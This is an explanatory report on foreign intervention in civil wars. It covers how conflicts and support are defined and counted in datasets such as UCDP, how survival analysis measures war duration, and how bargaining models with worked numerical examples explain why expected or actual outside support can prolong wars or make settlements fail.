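# Outside intervention in civil wars and its effect on duration and outcomes

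## What counts as intervention, and how its effects are measured

Outside intervention in a civil war is the use of resources by a foreign state or other foreign actor to affect the course of the war. The outsider may send its own soldiers, or only money and weapons. In their chapter of *What Do We Know about Civil Wars?* (2016), edited by Mason and Mitchell, Christopher Linebarger and Andrew Enterline report that there were more than four times as many civil wars as wars between states from 1946 to 1997, and that the civil wars lasted about four times as long on average.

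Most statistical studies find that civil wars with outside support tend to last longer, although such support might be expected to shorten them by helping one side win. It is much harder to establish whether the support causes the extra length, and researchers also disagree about which kinds of support matter. Patrick Regan, a political scientist who built some of the first datasets on the subject, attributes part of the disagreement to definitions. Two studies can reach opposite results because they counted different wars, or because only one included arms shipments.

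### Which conflicts count as civil wars

Researchers roughly agree that a civil war is a war between the government of a state and one or more organised groups inside that state. They disagree about how many people have to die before a conflict counts as one.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group with the most widely used lists, records an armed conflict in every calendar year in which fighting between a government and an organised opponent, over who governs or over territory, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths. It keeps the word "war" for years with at least 1,000. Regan's data include a conflict once it has caused 200 deaths in total. The Correlates of War project, an older American collection, requires 1,000 battle deaths in each year of a civil war. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* lists three further conditions: the fighting takes place inside the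 state, the national government takes part, and both sides put up effective resistance. UCDP also counts civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment, while Correlates of War based its threshold on military deaths alone.

The choice of death threshold changes the sample a great deal. *UCDP* (2026), the annual summary from Uppsala University's conflict data program, counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since 1946. Eight were between states, which leaves 57 within states. Only 13 of the 65 passed 1,000 deaths, and one of those was the war between Russia and Ukraine. Raising the threshold from 25 deaths to 1,000 therefore cuts the sample from 57 civil conflicts to at most 12.

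The threshold is a bigger problem for studies of duration, because it can also determine when a war starts and ends. *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War* (Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl 2019) shows this with Colombia. With a threshold of 25 deaths a year, Colombia had some form of conflict from 1964 to 2013, but with a threshold of 1,000 it had six separate wars, the longest lasting four years. The paper instead defines civil war as a violent challenge to the government's position as the final authority in the country, and counts a war as continuing through quieter years as long as that challenge stands. By this definition, Colombia had one war that ended in 1966 and another that lasted from 1978 to 2015.

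The same rule can also split one war into several. Many datasets list one continuous war in Afghanistan since 1978. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count four, with new ones starting in 1992, 1996 and 2001, because each time the old government fell and the new one faced armed challengers. A study that treats these as a single war misses three victories that failed to bring peace. When they substituted their list of wars in published studies on other questions, several results weakened or changed sign. In a study of power-sharing and democratic survival, the estimated effect of one type of power-sharing changed from harmful to helpful in countries that had been through a civil war.

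UCDP records a conflict as ended when deaths fall below 25 a year, so an "end" in its data does not always mean peace. If a victory, ceasefire or peace agreement ended the fighting, UCDP uses the date of that event. If the fighting faded without any of these, it uses 31 December of the last active year, which can add months to the war's recorded duration.

### What an outsider has to do

States try to influence each other all the time, so a definition of intervention that included every loan and speech would be too broad to be useful. In the late 1960s, the political scientist James Rosenau proposed two criteria. Intervention is convention-breaking, meaning that it departs from normal relations between the countries, and authority-targeting, meaning that it aims to change or preserve the structure of political authority in the other society. An airlift of weapons to a rebel army meets both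 criteria, unlike a trade agreement, which meets neither.

Rosenau was writing about interventions in general. Studies of civil wars usually use Regan's definition, which is the use of an actor's resources to affect the course of a civil conflict. Taken literally, this covers mediation and peacekeeping as well as arms, and some studies include them. This report deals mainly with military and economic support, and uses "patron" to mean an outside state or other actor that supports one side.

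UCDP's list of such support is narrower and more exact. The rules, which Meier (2022) sets out in the *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook*, require militarily relevant help from an outside party to one of the warring parties, with the intent to assist that party in that conflict. There are ten categories. Six of them cover most of what the literature discusses:

| Form of support | What it includes | What it leaves out |
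|---|---|---|
| Troops | Soldiers, pilots and drone operators who take part in combat | Trainers and technicians; foreign volunteers; private military companies |
| Weapons | Gifts, sales at token prices, any sale to rebels | Ordinary commercial sales between states |
| Funding | Loans, grants and cash for the war effort | Development and humanitarian aid |
| Territory | Bases, transit routes, sanctuary for fighters | Shelter for refugees; borders that a weak state cannot police |
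| Training | Instructors, military planners, technical know-how | Experts who operate equipment in combat |
| Intelligence | Maps of enemy positions, satellite images, intercepted signals | Direct use of the patron's own satellites |

Some kinds of help are excluded from one category but counted in another. Trainers count as training, and the use of a patron's satellites counts as access to infrastructure. Other kinds are left out of the data entirely. The data omit sales of tanks to a government at the market price, but count the same sales to rebels as support. They also omit a state that only refuels another state's bombers, because they cover only those who help a warring party directly.

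The requirement of intent also affects what counts as support. American help to Kurdish-led forces in Syria does not count as support against the Syrian government, because the United States gave it, at least nominally, to fight Islamic State. That decision is defensible, but weapons can be used for a second purpose once they arrive, and a study of how long the Kurdish conflict with Damascus lasted would leave them out.

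UCDP calls a conflict "internationalised" only when foreign troops fight alongside a party, so the term excludes wars in which outside backers send only money and weapons.

### Help for one side, for both, or for neither

Biased intervention supports only one side. The help several African governments gave the Congolese government in 1998 was government-biased, and NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya was rebel-biased. In a balanced intervention, both sides have outside support, usually from rival patrons. In Angola, the Soviet Union and Cuba backed the governing MPLA, while the United States and South Africa backed the rebel movement UNITA. Neutral intervention does not aim to help either side win. For example, United Nations peacekeepers went to Rwanda in 1993 to supervise a peace agreement.

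Most studies label intervention "balanced" even when the two sides receive very unequal support. If one patron sends the government an armoured division and another sends the rebels a few crates of ammunition, the war gets the same label as Angola. Han and Keskin (2025), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, find that earlier work variously calls the same basic situation "counter-intervention", "balanced intervention" and "competitive intervention".

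Whether a study labels whole wars or single months also affects its results, though less visibly. Suppose one neighbour helps the government in the first year of a war and then stops, and another helps the rebels in the fourth. A study that gives each war a single label will probably classify this war as balanced, while one that labels each month will find two spells of biased intervention and no balanced intervention. UCDP's variable for "support to both sides" records a single outsider that helped both parties in the same year, perhaps because it switched allegiance, so using it to measure rival patrons would miss nearly all of them. The UCDP support data exclude neutral intervention by design, because support counts only if its goal is victory for the recipient.

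With those cautions, foreign support is common in civil wars. Using the Uppsala data for 1975 to 2017, Han and Keskin find that foreign states intervened in 145 of 187 civil war episodes, or 78 per cent. Both the government and the rebels had outside backing in 66 episodes, and one side had it in 79. No foreign state was involved in the other 42. Of the 66 two-sided cases, 59 had more than one supporter per side. In *External support in civil wars and other armed conflicts*, Davis, Karlén and colleagues give the more cautious figure of at least two-thirds of conflicts within states since 1975.

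Any comparison between wars with and without patrons depends on the group of 42, which is small and unlikely to be a random sample because patrons choose which wars to get involved in (the selection effect).

*External support in armed conflicts* (Meier, Karlén and colleagues, 2023) reports a dramatic increase over time in the number of supporters, a growing share of support for governments, and a shift towards direct military intervention as the main form of support. Some of this may come from how UCDP counts coalitions. It enters each contributing country separately, and if one member of a coalition with a joint mandate fights, every member that deployed troops counts as a provider of troops. According to the codebook, this inflates the count in years with large coalitions. The support data stop in 2017, although UCDP's list of conflicts runs to 2025, so the prevalence figures leave out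 the war that began in Sudan in 2023.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

Researchers compare the length of wars using survival analysis, a set of methods from medicine and engineering for studying the time until something happens. The main quantity is the hazard, the chance that a war still going on ends in the next month or year, so a lower hazard means longer wars.

The arithmetic is easy if the hazard stays constant. Call it *h*. The share of wars still going on after *t* months is then

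S(t) = (1 − h)^t

and a plot of this share against time is the survival curve. The average war lasts 1/*h* months. With a monthly hazard of 2 per cent the average is 50 months, and with 1 per cent it is 100. The curve shows more than the average does. At 2 per cent, about 9 per cent of wars are still going on after ten years; at 1 per cent, about 30 per cent are. Halving the hazard doubles the average length but more than triples the share of wars that last a decade.

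A hazard ratio is one hazard divided by another. If wars with a patron have a monthly hazard of 1 per cent and otherwise similar wars without one have a monthly hazard of 2 per cent, the hazard ratio for support is 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that support is associated with longer wars, and a ratio above 1 with shorter ones.

Some wars are still being fought when the data stop. Statisticians call these observations censored, because the researcher knows only the war's minimum length. In an invented example of ten wars, eight ended after an average of 26 months, for a total of 208 months. The other two had each run for 96 months when the data stopped, which brings the total to 400. Dropping the two unfinished wars gives an average length of 26 months, and treating them as if they ended on the last day of the data gives 40. A better estimate divides the eight endings by all 400 months in which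 a war could have ended, which gives a hazard of 2 per cent a month and an average length of 50 months. Unfinished wars are usually the long ones, so dropping them or treating them as finished makes wars look shorter than they are.

Working month by month also lets a study count support from the month it arrives. A war that ends in its third month has had little time to attract a patron. If a study instead sorted wars by whether they ever had support, the supported wars would last longer on average even if support had no effect.

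Real hazards are not constant. Linebarger and Enterline's chapter in Mason and Mitchell reports that military victories tend to come early, and that after about five years a negotiated settlement becomes the most likely ending. Many studies therefore use the Cox proportional hazards model, in which the hazard can rise and fall over a war's life in any pattern, and support multiplies it by the same factor throughout:

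h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard without support, *x* is 1 in months with support and 0 otherwise, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. The model makes the strong assumption that support changes the hazard by the same factor throughout the war. If support helps a side to win in the first year but prolongs a stalemate afterwards, the model will average the two effects and may show almost no effect. Averaging across different kinds of ending can hide just as much. The competing risks method addresses that problem by estimating a separate hazard for each kind.

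### Why the two sides fight when they could settle

To explain why support should lengthen a war, most researchers start from the bargaining model, which James Fearon put into its standard form in 1995. War destroys lives and resources, so for any outcome that fighting might produce, there should be a peaceful deal that leaves both sides better off. Researchers use the model to make this argument precise and then to study what stops the two sides from finding that deal.

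Suppose the government and the rebels dispute something worth 1, such as control of the state's revenue. If they fight, the rebels win all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise the government keeps it. Fighting costs the rebels *c_R* and the government *c_G*, in the same units. The expected value of war is *p − c_R* for the rebels and *1 − p − c_G* for the government.

Now consider a peaceful division that gives the rebels a share *x*. They prefer it to war if x is greater than p − c_R. The government keeps 1 − x, and prefers that to war if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_G, which is the same as x being less than p + c_G. Every share between

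p − c_R and p + c_G

beats war for both sides. This is the bargaining range. Its width is c_R + c_G, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

Suppose the rebels have a 40 per cent chance of winning, and war would cost them 0.1 of what is at stake and the government 0.15. Both sides would then prefer any deal that gives the rebels a share between 0.3 and 0.55 to fighting. If a patron openly arms the rebels and raises their chance to 60 per cent, the range moves up to between 0.5 and 0.75 but stays the same width. The rebels can demand more, but both sides still have a reason to settle. Even if the patron also bore all the rebels' costs, deals between 0.6 and 0.75 would remain. In this simple model, open foreign support changes the terms of peace without ruling it out, so if support prolongs wars, the reason must be something the model leaves out.

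One standard explanation is private information, meaning something a side knows about its strength, resolve or backing that its opponent does not, and that it has reason to misstate. In the original example, suppose the rebels hold a secret promise of weapons that gives them a 70 per cent chance of winning. They will accept nothing below 0.6, but the government still believes their chance is 40 per cent and will not go above 0.55, so no offer satisfies both. The rebels could announce the promise, but rebels with no patron would gain from making the same claim, so the government has little reason to believe it. Fighting gradually provides some of the evidence that talk cannot, because battlefield results show how strong each side is.

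The other candidate is a commitment problem, meaning that a side cannot bind itself to keep a deal once its relative power has grown. This can happen even when both sides agree on every number. Suppose the government offers the rebels a share of 0.45, well inside the range, if they disarm. Once they disarm, their chance of winning a new war falls to 10 per cent, and by the same formula the minimum share they would accept drops to zero. The government could then take back almost everything. The rebels can foresee this and may prefer to fight now, while they still have an army.

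A neutral outsider can in principle solve this by guaranteeing the deal, which is much of the case for peacekeeping, but the guarantee has to be believable. In Rwanda, the government and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front signed the Arusha Accords in 1993 under international supervision. After attackers targeted the peacekeepers in 1994, the United Nations withdrew most of the force, and the accords collapsed in renewed war and genocide. A patron that arms one side can make a deal harder to keep, because its help may grow or stop after the signing and change *p* again.

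## Formal models of bargaining when support is expected

A patron can affect a conflict before it sends any support. If the government and the rebels both expect a neighbouring state to provide weapons once fighting starts, the rebels can demand more and the government has a reason to concede more. Expecting help may also make the rebels more willing to fight, which would make war more likely.

In *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention* (2002), the political scientist Rupen Cetinyan uses a bargaining model to explain why ethnic groups that are weak relative to the state rebel about as often as strong ones, although they have worse prospects in a war. In the model, all the relevant actors behave strategically, and a group's power, including any power it draws from access to outside help, affects how the state treats the group but not how likely the group is to rebel.

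### Support that both sides foresee

In the basic bargaining model, help that everyone expects moves the bargaining range without narrowing it, just as openly delivered weapons do. In an invented case, the dispute is worth 1, war would cost each side 0.1, and the rebels have a 0.3 chance of winning. Both sides then prefer a settlement to war if it gives the rebels between 0.2 and 0.4. If everyone expects a patron to raise the rebels' chance to 0.5, the range becomes 0.4 to 0.6.

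Expected support changes the deal. If the government makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer the least that the rebels would accept, so expected help doubles their share from 0.2 to 0.4. The government gives up the extra 0.2 because conceding leaves it with 0.6, while a war against supported rebels would be worth only 0.4 to it. The patron has a large influence without spending anything, but data on support in armed conflicts would omit this case because there was neither a conflict nor any support.

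Cetinyan also infers that greater mistreatment by the state should not go together with greater outside intervention on the group's behalf, and reports support for the model in data on ethnic minorities. Erin Jenne's *A Bargaining Theory of Minority Demands* makes a compatible argument that a minority that believes it has no outside support will accommodate the state, even under significant repression. Jenne studied the Hungarians of Vojvodina, in Serbia, during the 1990s. In the bargaining model, a group with no patron has a low *p* and has to accept a low share, however badly the government behaves.

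The same reasoning applies to the dispute over moral hazard, the claim that promises of rescue encourage minorities to turn to violence. A promise that emboldens the rebels should also lead the government to offer them better terms, provided that the government knows about the promise and believes it.

The government must also be able to change the terms. Suppose an old agreement gives the rebels' region a share of 0.25. That was enough to keep the peace when war was worth 0.2 to the rebels, but it is too little once expected help raises the value of war to 0.4. A government that can raise the share to 0.4 will do so. If a hostile parliament or army forbids any concession, the rebels will fight, and support will lead to war even though it was foreseen. Cetinyan's result is best read as a baseline for cases where help is common knowledge, changes only the odds of victory, and stays available,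 and where the government is free to adjust its offer. In practice, each of these conditions often fails.

### A patron that pays the rebels' costs

Much outside support lowers the rebels' costs of war as well as raising their chance of winning. Money pays the fighters, and a sanctuary across the border protects them and their families. Suppose the rebels' chance of winning stays at 0.5, but a patron covers most of their costs, so *c_R* falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The lowest share they would accept rises from 0.4 to 0.48. The most the government would concede is still 0.6, so the range of settlements both sides would accept narrows from 0.2 to 0.12.

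A narrower bargaining range leaves less room for mistakes, although it does not cause war by itself. If both sides have full information and can trust the deal, a range of 0.12 works as well as one of 0.2, because they need only one acceptable division. But suppose the government underestimates the rebels' chance of winning by 0.15 and so refuses to offer more than 0.45. Rebels who bear their own costs of fighting would accept anything above 0.4, so a deal is still possible. Rebels who insist on at least 0.48 will not reach a deal until the government raises its estimate.

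Support for the government also narrows the range of acceptable deals, but from the other end. If a second patron cuts the government's costs to 0.02 as well, only deals between 0.48 and 0.52 remain. Support from opposing patrons can therefore make a settlement more fragile even when it leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged.

The range disappears only if a patron pays more than the war costs. If the rebels made a net profit of 0.15 from fighting, *c_R* would be −0.15, and they would demand at least 0.65, but the government would offer at most 0.6.

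### Help that only the rebels know about

Patrons often keep their promises secret. Suppose again that help raises the rebels' chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5, and that each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The rebels know whether help is coming, but the government only assigns it a probability *q*.

Only two offers make sense. An offer of 0.4 satisfies the rebels whether or not they have a patron, and leaves the government with 0.6 for certain. An offer of 0.2 satisfies only rebels without a patron. If the government makes the low offer, it keeps 0.8 when no help is coming. When help is coming, the rebels refuse, and the government gets the value of a war against supported rebels, which is 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. On average the low offer yields

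0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.8 − 0.4q

This is more than 0.6 whenever *q* is below one half. A government that thinks help is unlikely will therefore make the low offer, and war follows with probability *q*.

At *q* = 0.1, the low offer yields 0.76 on average and carries a 10 per cent risk of war. At *q* = 0.4, it yields 0.64 and the risk is 40 per cent. At *q* = 0.6, it would yield only 0.56, so the government offers 0.4 and there is no war. The risk of war therefore rises with the probability of support until that probability reaches one half, then drops to zero. The drop would be less abrupt with many possible levels of support, but expected support should still be most dangerous when the government thinks it possible but unlikely enough to risk the low offer.

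In this example, an offer of 0.4 would always have kept the peace. The government chose not to make it because that is a lot to concede to rebels who probably have no patron.

Announcing the promise would not help, since rebels without a patron would gain 0.2 from a successful bluff. A visible deployment or a public treaty might be more convincing, because the patron would lose something by backing out. Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth (2017), in *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War*, credit the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner with the argument that credible promises of intervention should reduce uncertainty and so lower the risk of violence. But many promises are not credible.

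Uncertainty about support causes war in this model only when one side knows more than the other. If both sides are equally unsure and put the chance of help at *q*, the rebels' overall chance of winning is 0.3 + 0.2*q*, and both sides prefer any share between 0.2 + 0.2*q* and 0.4 + 0.2*q* to war. When *q* is one half, for example, that range is 0.3 to 0.5. Its width is 0.2 for every value of *q*, so shared uncertainty changes the terms of the deal, as foreseen support does, but still leaves a deal that both sides prefer to war.

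Bargaining becomes difficult again if each side is confident of its own patron's support. Suppose each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of victory. The rebels will demand at least 0.6, and the government will concede at most 0.4. Sambanis and colleagues cite historical research describing a similar situation in Angola. Before Portugal left in 1975, each rival movement could expect foreign backing and thought it had a good chance of winning, which made negotiation less attractive.

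Private information usually explains why wars start better than why they last, because fighting gradually shows each side how strong the other is. Albornoz and Hauk (2010) argue in *Civil War and Foreign Influence* that a patron can undo this learning. How much help arrives depends on changing politics in the patron's own country, such as who is in office and how popular they are, and the side allied with the patron understands these politics better than its opponent does. A government might learn after two years of war what the rebels' patron was willing to send, and then an election abroad could make that knowledge out of date. This seems one of the more plausible ways private information could prolong supported wars, though it requires the rebels to have good access to their patron's thinking.

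### Support that may not last

Even when both sides know exactly what help the rebels have now, the rebels may worry about losing it later. Suppose a country produces revenue worth 1 in each of five periods, and a war in any period gives the winner all the revenue from then on. War imposes a one-time cost of 0.1 on each side. The rebels have a patron now, so their chance of winning is 0.5, but both sides know the patron will leave after this period and the chance will then fall to 0.2.

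If the rebels fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4. To prevent war, the government can give them at most all of the current period's revenue, worth 1. From the next period the rebels are weak. With four periods left, war would be worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.7 to them, so the government has no reason to give them more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 to the rebels, which is less than 2.4, so they fight.

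Both sides would have done better with an equal split in every period, which would give each 2.5, than with war, which gives each 2.4. But the government cannot commit to giving the rebels half once the patron has gone. The result does not depend much on who makes the offers. Even if the rebels later obtained the best terms that the government would still prefer to war, they would get 0.9 from the last four periods, for a total of 1.9, which is less than the 2.4 from war.

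War breaks out in this example because the support is temporary. If the patron stayed for good, the rebels could expect at least 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.9 from the later periods, and a modest payment now would be enough to prevent war. The government can also prevent war if the rebels' strength will fall only slightly. If their later chance of winning is 0.2, for example, it can still buy them off as long as their current chance is 0.36 or less. In this model, war occurs only if the rebels' strength will fall so far and so fast that an immediate payment can't make up for the loss.

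The same arithmetic works in reverse when help is coming. If the rebels' chance of winning is 0.2 now and will be 0.5 from the next period, war now is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 = 3.9 to the government. Peace is worth at most 3.1, which is all of the first period's revenue plus the best later deal the rebels would accept. The government therefore attacks before the patron arrives.

Albornoz and Hauk (2014), in *Civil war and U.S. foreign influence*, built a fuller model of this problem. A government and an opposition bargain over the country's income in every period, with no fixed end. At the start of each period, chance determines whether the foreign government's cost of intervening is low, with probability λ, or prohibitively high. If the cost is low, the foreign government offers to help the opposition. The two domestic sides see whether it has made an offer, then either divide the income or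 fight. War permanently ends the bargaining. The winner keeps everything, but only a fraction σ of the income survives in each later period.

Let *p* be the opposition's chance of winning without help and *p_f* its chance with help. Let δ, a number below 1, measure how much the two sides value the next period relative to this one. When no help is available today, the government is strong for the moment, but may face a supported opposition tomorrow. It prefers war if

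λ > [1 − σ + σp(1 − δ)] / [σδ(p_f − p)]

When help is available today, the opposition is the side with a temporary advantage. It prefers war if

λ < [σp_f + σδ(1 − p) − 1] / [σδ(p_f − p)]

Under these two conditions, the government attacks when help for the opposition is likely to come later, because it would then have to bargain from weakness, and the opposition fights when its help is unlikely to come again. The table illustrates both conditions with invented values, where help raises the opposition's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6 and δ is 0.9.

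| Share of income that survives a war | Government attacks in a period without help if λ is | Opposition fights in a period with help if λ is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | above 0.20 | below 0.74 |
| 0.85 | above 0.55 | below 0.40 |
| 0.70 | never | never |

When war destroys only 5 per cent of later income, whichever side is currently strong wants to fight if λ is between 0.20 and 0.74. When war destroys 15 per cent, neither side wants to fight if λ is between 0.40 and 0.55. When it destroys 30 per cent, both sides prefer to bargain whatever the chance of help.

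Both sides observe the patron's choice, so secrecy does not cause the war in this model. The model differs from Cetinyan's result because the rebels' strength can change after a deal, and the weaker side cannot credibly promise concessions that it will later have no reason to make. If help were certain to come in every period, or certain never to come, this problem would disappear and only the terms of the deal would change. Albornoz and Hauk present their model as an example of a general argument by Robert Powell, a theorist of bargaining and war, that rapid shifts in power make peaceful deals impossible to keep.

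Formal models also explain why a patron's help is so unreliable. In one model, a leader weighs the economic gain from a friendly government abroad, the cost of the resources, a personal or ideological cost, and the effect on popularity at home. Success raises the leader's approval. Failure lowers it only if the public finds out, which it may not if the operation was secret. An unpopular leader has more to gain and less to lose, and so may gamble on intervention to stay in power. The model also implies that patrons are more willing to help when the opposition already has more resources of its own and the government has fewer. Comparisons of supported and unsupported rebels can therefore mislead, because the supported ones may have been stronger to begin with.

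To test the account of the patron's motives, Albornoz and Hauk compared American politics with civil wars around the world from 1937 to 1997. They estimated that civil war was 60 per cent more common under Republican presidents, and 2 per cent more common with each fall of one percentage point in presidential approval. They caution that this is not conclusive evidence that American intervention caused or prolonged the wars. It also does not test the bargaining problem directly, since it does not show what governments and rebels expected or why their talks failed.

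The 2010 version of their work contains a starker variant, in which the patron's offer lapses if the rebels turn it down. Suppose that the country's income is 1, that 0.8 of it would survive a war, and that the patron would raise the rebels' chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. War with the patron's support is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the rebels. The government might offer them 0.4 to keep the peace, but once they accept, the patron's offer lapses and the government can cut the payment to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the rebels fight. Even if the patron demanded 0.32 of the surviving 0.8 as its reward for a victory, the rebels would be no worse off than under the deal the government would honour. This variant assumes that the government can take back everything it has offered. If it could pay the 0.4 at once, in a form it could not recover, the deal might hold.

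These models treat war as a single costly lottery, so they do not predict how long a war will last. Albornoz and Hauk suggest that bargaining can also take place during a war, in which case a potential patron prolongs the fighting by breaking up peace talks. This interpretation is reasonable for talks that fail because one side is waiting for help or trying to use it before it ends, but it leaves out everything that happens on the battlefield between rounds of talks.

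### Rewards that a peace deal cannot bring

A patron can also offer the rebels something that they will receive only if they win. Albornoz and Hauk give the example of a foreign government that will invest in the country or open its markets only once its ally is in power. Suppose this would be worth *z* to the rebels, the country's income is worth 1, and 0.8 of it would survive a war. If each side has a 0.5 chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × (0.8 + *z*) to the rebels and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the incumbent government, which would therefore concede at most 0.6. No deal is possible if *z* is greater than 0.4, because war is then worth more than 0.6 to the rebels.

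The general condition for fighting is that *p_f* × *z* is greater than what the war would destroy. The same condition holds if the patron's gift goes only to the rebel leaders, as long as they decide whether to fight. A patron may find this much cheaper than enriching a whole movement. Support for the government can have the same effect. If a government would receive foreign investment after a victory but not under a shared settlement, it may prefer to fight on.

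A commitment problem can still prevent a peaceful settlement, even when the patron's reward makes peace unattractive. In principle, the two sides could let the patron's ally take power peacefully and share the gains, or draw lots with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. Albornoz and Hauk argue that the loser of the draw would have every reason to break the agreement and start a war anyway.

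Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth build their model around rewards of this kind and connect them with ethnic identity. A government associated with one group faces a region associated with another. If the region's leaders decide to rebel, both sides first choose how much to arm. The government then offers a division of the disputed income, and the rebels either accept it or fight. War costs each side *F*. If the rebels win, they secede, keep all the income, and receive economic benefits *S*, which their sponsor provides only after secession. They also escape an alienation cost *D*, the burden of living under a government they regard as foreign. A settlement divides only the income, so rebels who accept one do not receive *S* and still bear *D*.

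If *w* is the rebels' chance of winning, the two sides can settle as long as

2F ≥ w × (S + D)

The left side is what a war would destroy, and the right side is what it would create on average, because secession and its benefits can come only through war. When the right side is larger, the two parties together expect more from war than from peace, and no division of the income can satisfy both.

Sambanis and colleagues say that rewards contingent on fighting can produce a war without private information or a commitment problem, the two explanations in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The claim assumes that the sponsor's conditions are fixed. If the sponsor could offer the same benefits to a region that stayed in the country, or the rebels could secede by agreement and compensate the government, a peaceful deal would be available again. The model does not examine why the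 sponsor sets these conditions. It also differs from Cetinyan's result, in which outside help adds to the group's power, because the sponsor instead increases what the rebels gain, and only if they win.

An example with invented numbers shows how expected support can turn peace into rebellion and rebellion into war. Suppose the disputed income is 1, *F* is 0.1, arms cost both sides the same, and, for now, identity plays no role. The region receives 0.18 of the income under the existing arrangement. Without a sponsor, rebellion would bring it 0.15 after the costs of arming, so it does not rebel. If a sponsor promises benefits of 0.2 after secession, rebellion is worth 0.20, so the region rebels and the government averts war by offering a better settlement. If the sponsor promises 0.5, the rebels arm more heavily and their chance of winning rises to 0.6. The expected gain from secession is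 then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. War follows because this gain exceeds the 0.2 that fighting would cost the two sides together.

The middle step depends on the assumption that the original share of 0.18 is fixed until the region rebels. A government that anticipated the promise could have raised the share to 0.20 and avoided the rebellion, which is the kind of adjustment Cetinyan expects. War in the last step does not depend on this assumption in the same way, because the sponsor's reward has made every peaceful division unacceptable to one side or the other.

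A sponsor can also pay rebels simply for being in revolt. In the paper's equations, the rebels keep this money whether the revolt ends in a settlement or a war, so it makes rebellion more likely without affecting the choice between settlement and war. Money that stopped once the rebels signed a deal would affect that choice too, because it would offset their costs of fighting.

A draft from January 2017 describes a model in which "external intervention is needed to cause rebellion and civil war". In a later version, Sambanis and colleagues make the weaker claim that polarisation between ethnic groups is often insufficient for war without the prospect of intervention. The equations support the weaker claim. In the example, war becomes possible once *S* and *D* together exceed about 0.35. If alienation contributes 0.3, a small promise of foreign support is enough, and if it contributes 0.4,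 war is possible without a sponsor. A patron therefore needs to promise less support to start a war in a more divided country.

In the later version, alienation also grows as the two sides arm. Preparing for war along ethnic lines makes people more conscious of the division, which raises *D* and makes a settlement harder to reach. If identities are fixed, a patron that makes weapons cheaper for the government lowers the rebels' chance of winning and so makes rebellion less attractive. If arming also drives the groups apart, the same weapons may increase the risk of war. Which effect is larger depends on the balance of power, and deterrence may well outweigh alienation when the government is already much stronger.

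Sambanis and colleagues illustrate the argument with Ukraine, which had no separatist violence up to the autumn of 2013. Earlier governments in Kyiv had balanced between Russia and the West abroad, and between the eastern and western regions at home. In 2013 the European Union and Russia offered rival trade arrangements that appealed to different regions, and Russia added sanctions and then an offer of 15 billion dollars in aid. They argue that the competing expectations of support made it harder for any government to hold the regions together. The sequence fits the model, but they chose Ukraine to illustrate it, and it is unclear from the events how much of the polarisation came from the foreign offers and how much from the simultaneous domestic crisis.

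## Formal models of support once fighting has begun

Each side in a civil war has to keep deciding whether to fight on or accept the best terms available. Outside support can make the recipient more willing to fight and its opponent more willing to give up. Whether the war gets longer or shorter depends on which effect is larger.

### The choice between fighting on and settling

Patrick Regan describes this choice with a simple decision rule. Victory is worth U_win to a side, defeat U_lose, and a negotiated settlement U_neg. If the side puts its own chance of victory at *p*, fighting on is worth p × U_win + (1 − p) × U_lose. It prefers this to the settlement when

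p > (U_neg − U_lose) / (U_win − U_lose)

Suppose victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and the settlement on offer gives the rebels 0.4 and the government 0.6. Each side fights on if it thinks its chance of winning is greater than its share. If the rebels estimate their chance at 0.5 and the government estimates its own at 0.65, the war continues. The two estimates add up to 1.15, so at least one side is too optimistic, and no other division would satisfy both.

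This example leaves out the cost of further fighting. If fighting costs each side 0.1, their combined costs of 0.2 exceed their excess optimism of 0.15, and both would do better with a settlement that gave the rebels 0.42. But if patrons cover most of these costs, so that each side bears only 0.04, no division satisfies both and the war goes on.

A patron can also keep a side fighting by making defeat less painful. If the rebels can retreat to a safe haven abroad, losing might be worth 0.1 to them instead of 0. The chance of winning they need to keep fighting then falls from 40 to 33 per cent, so rebels who put that chance at 35 per cent will now fight on, even though they are no more likely to win.

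Fighting should gradually correct excessive optimism, but matched support can interfere with that correction. Suppose each army has a strength of 10, its chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, and each patron sends another 5. The true odds are still even. But if each side counts all of its own supplies and expects only 2 of the enemy's 5 to arrive, each puts its chance at 15/27, or 0.56. This mistake is easy to make, especially when the aid is money that the enemy can spend on anything. A side that loses a battle can also blame the loss, sometimes correctly, on a shortage that the next shipment will end.

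Large and visible support for one side makes such mistakes less likely and should lead the opponent to concede more. Regan's rule omits this adjustment because it treats the settlement on offer as fixed.

### Why a balance of power may prolong a war

Kydd (2017) argues in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* that civil wars can last a long time even when both sides judge their chances correctly, because the parties usually prefer risk. They would rather gamble on winning everything than accept a guaranteed compromise worth as much as the gamble's average payoff.

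Most rebellions begin against a much stronger state and fail, so they attract leaders who will accept a small chance of victory and a large chance of death rather than compromise. Incumbents dislike compromise because, if they let the rebels organise freely, the rebels may grow strong enough to take full power. Kydd gives the example of Rhodesia, where the white-minority government accepted majority rule in return for legal protection of property. Robert Mugabe won the election that followed, consolidated power and eventually expropriated white farmers.

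Kydd's argument about incumbents describes a commitment problem more than a taste for gambling. The government would value half the country half as much as the whole if it could be sure of keeping that half. Kydd acknowledges that Fearon argued the opposite, that peace strengthens the government and the rebels have to worry about broken promises. Kydd's argument about rebels applies best to the founders of a rebellion. By Kydd's own reasoning, more cautious people join once a rebellion looks likely to succeed, so the leaders of a movement that a patron has sustained for years may have a different attitude to risk.

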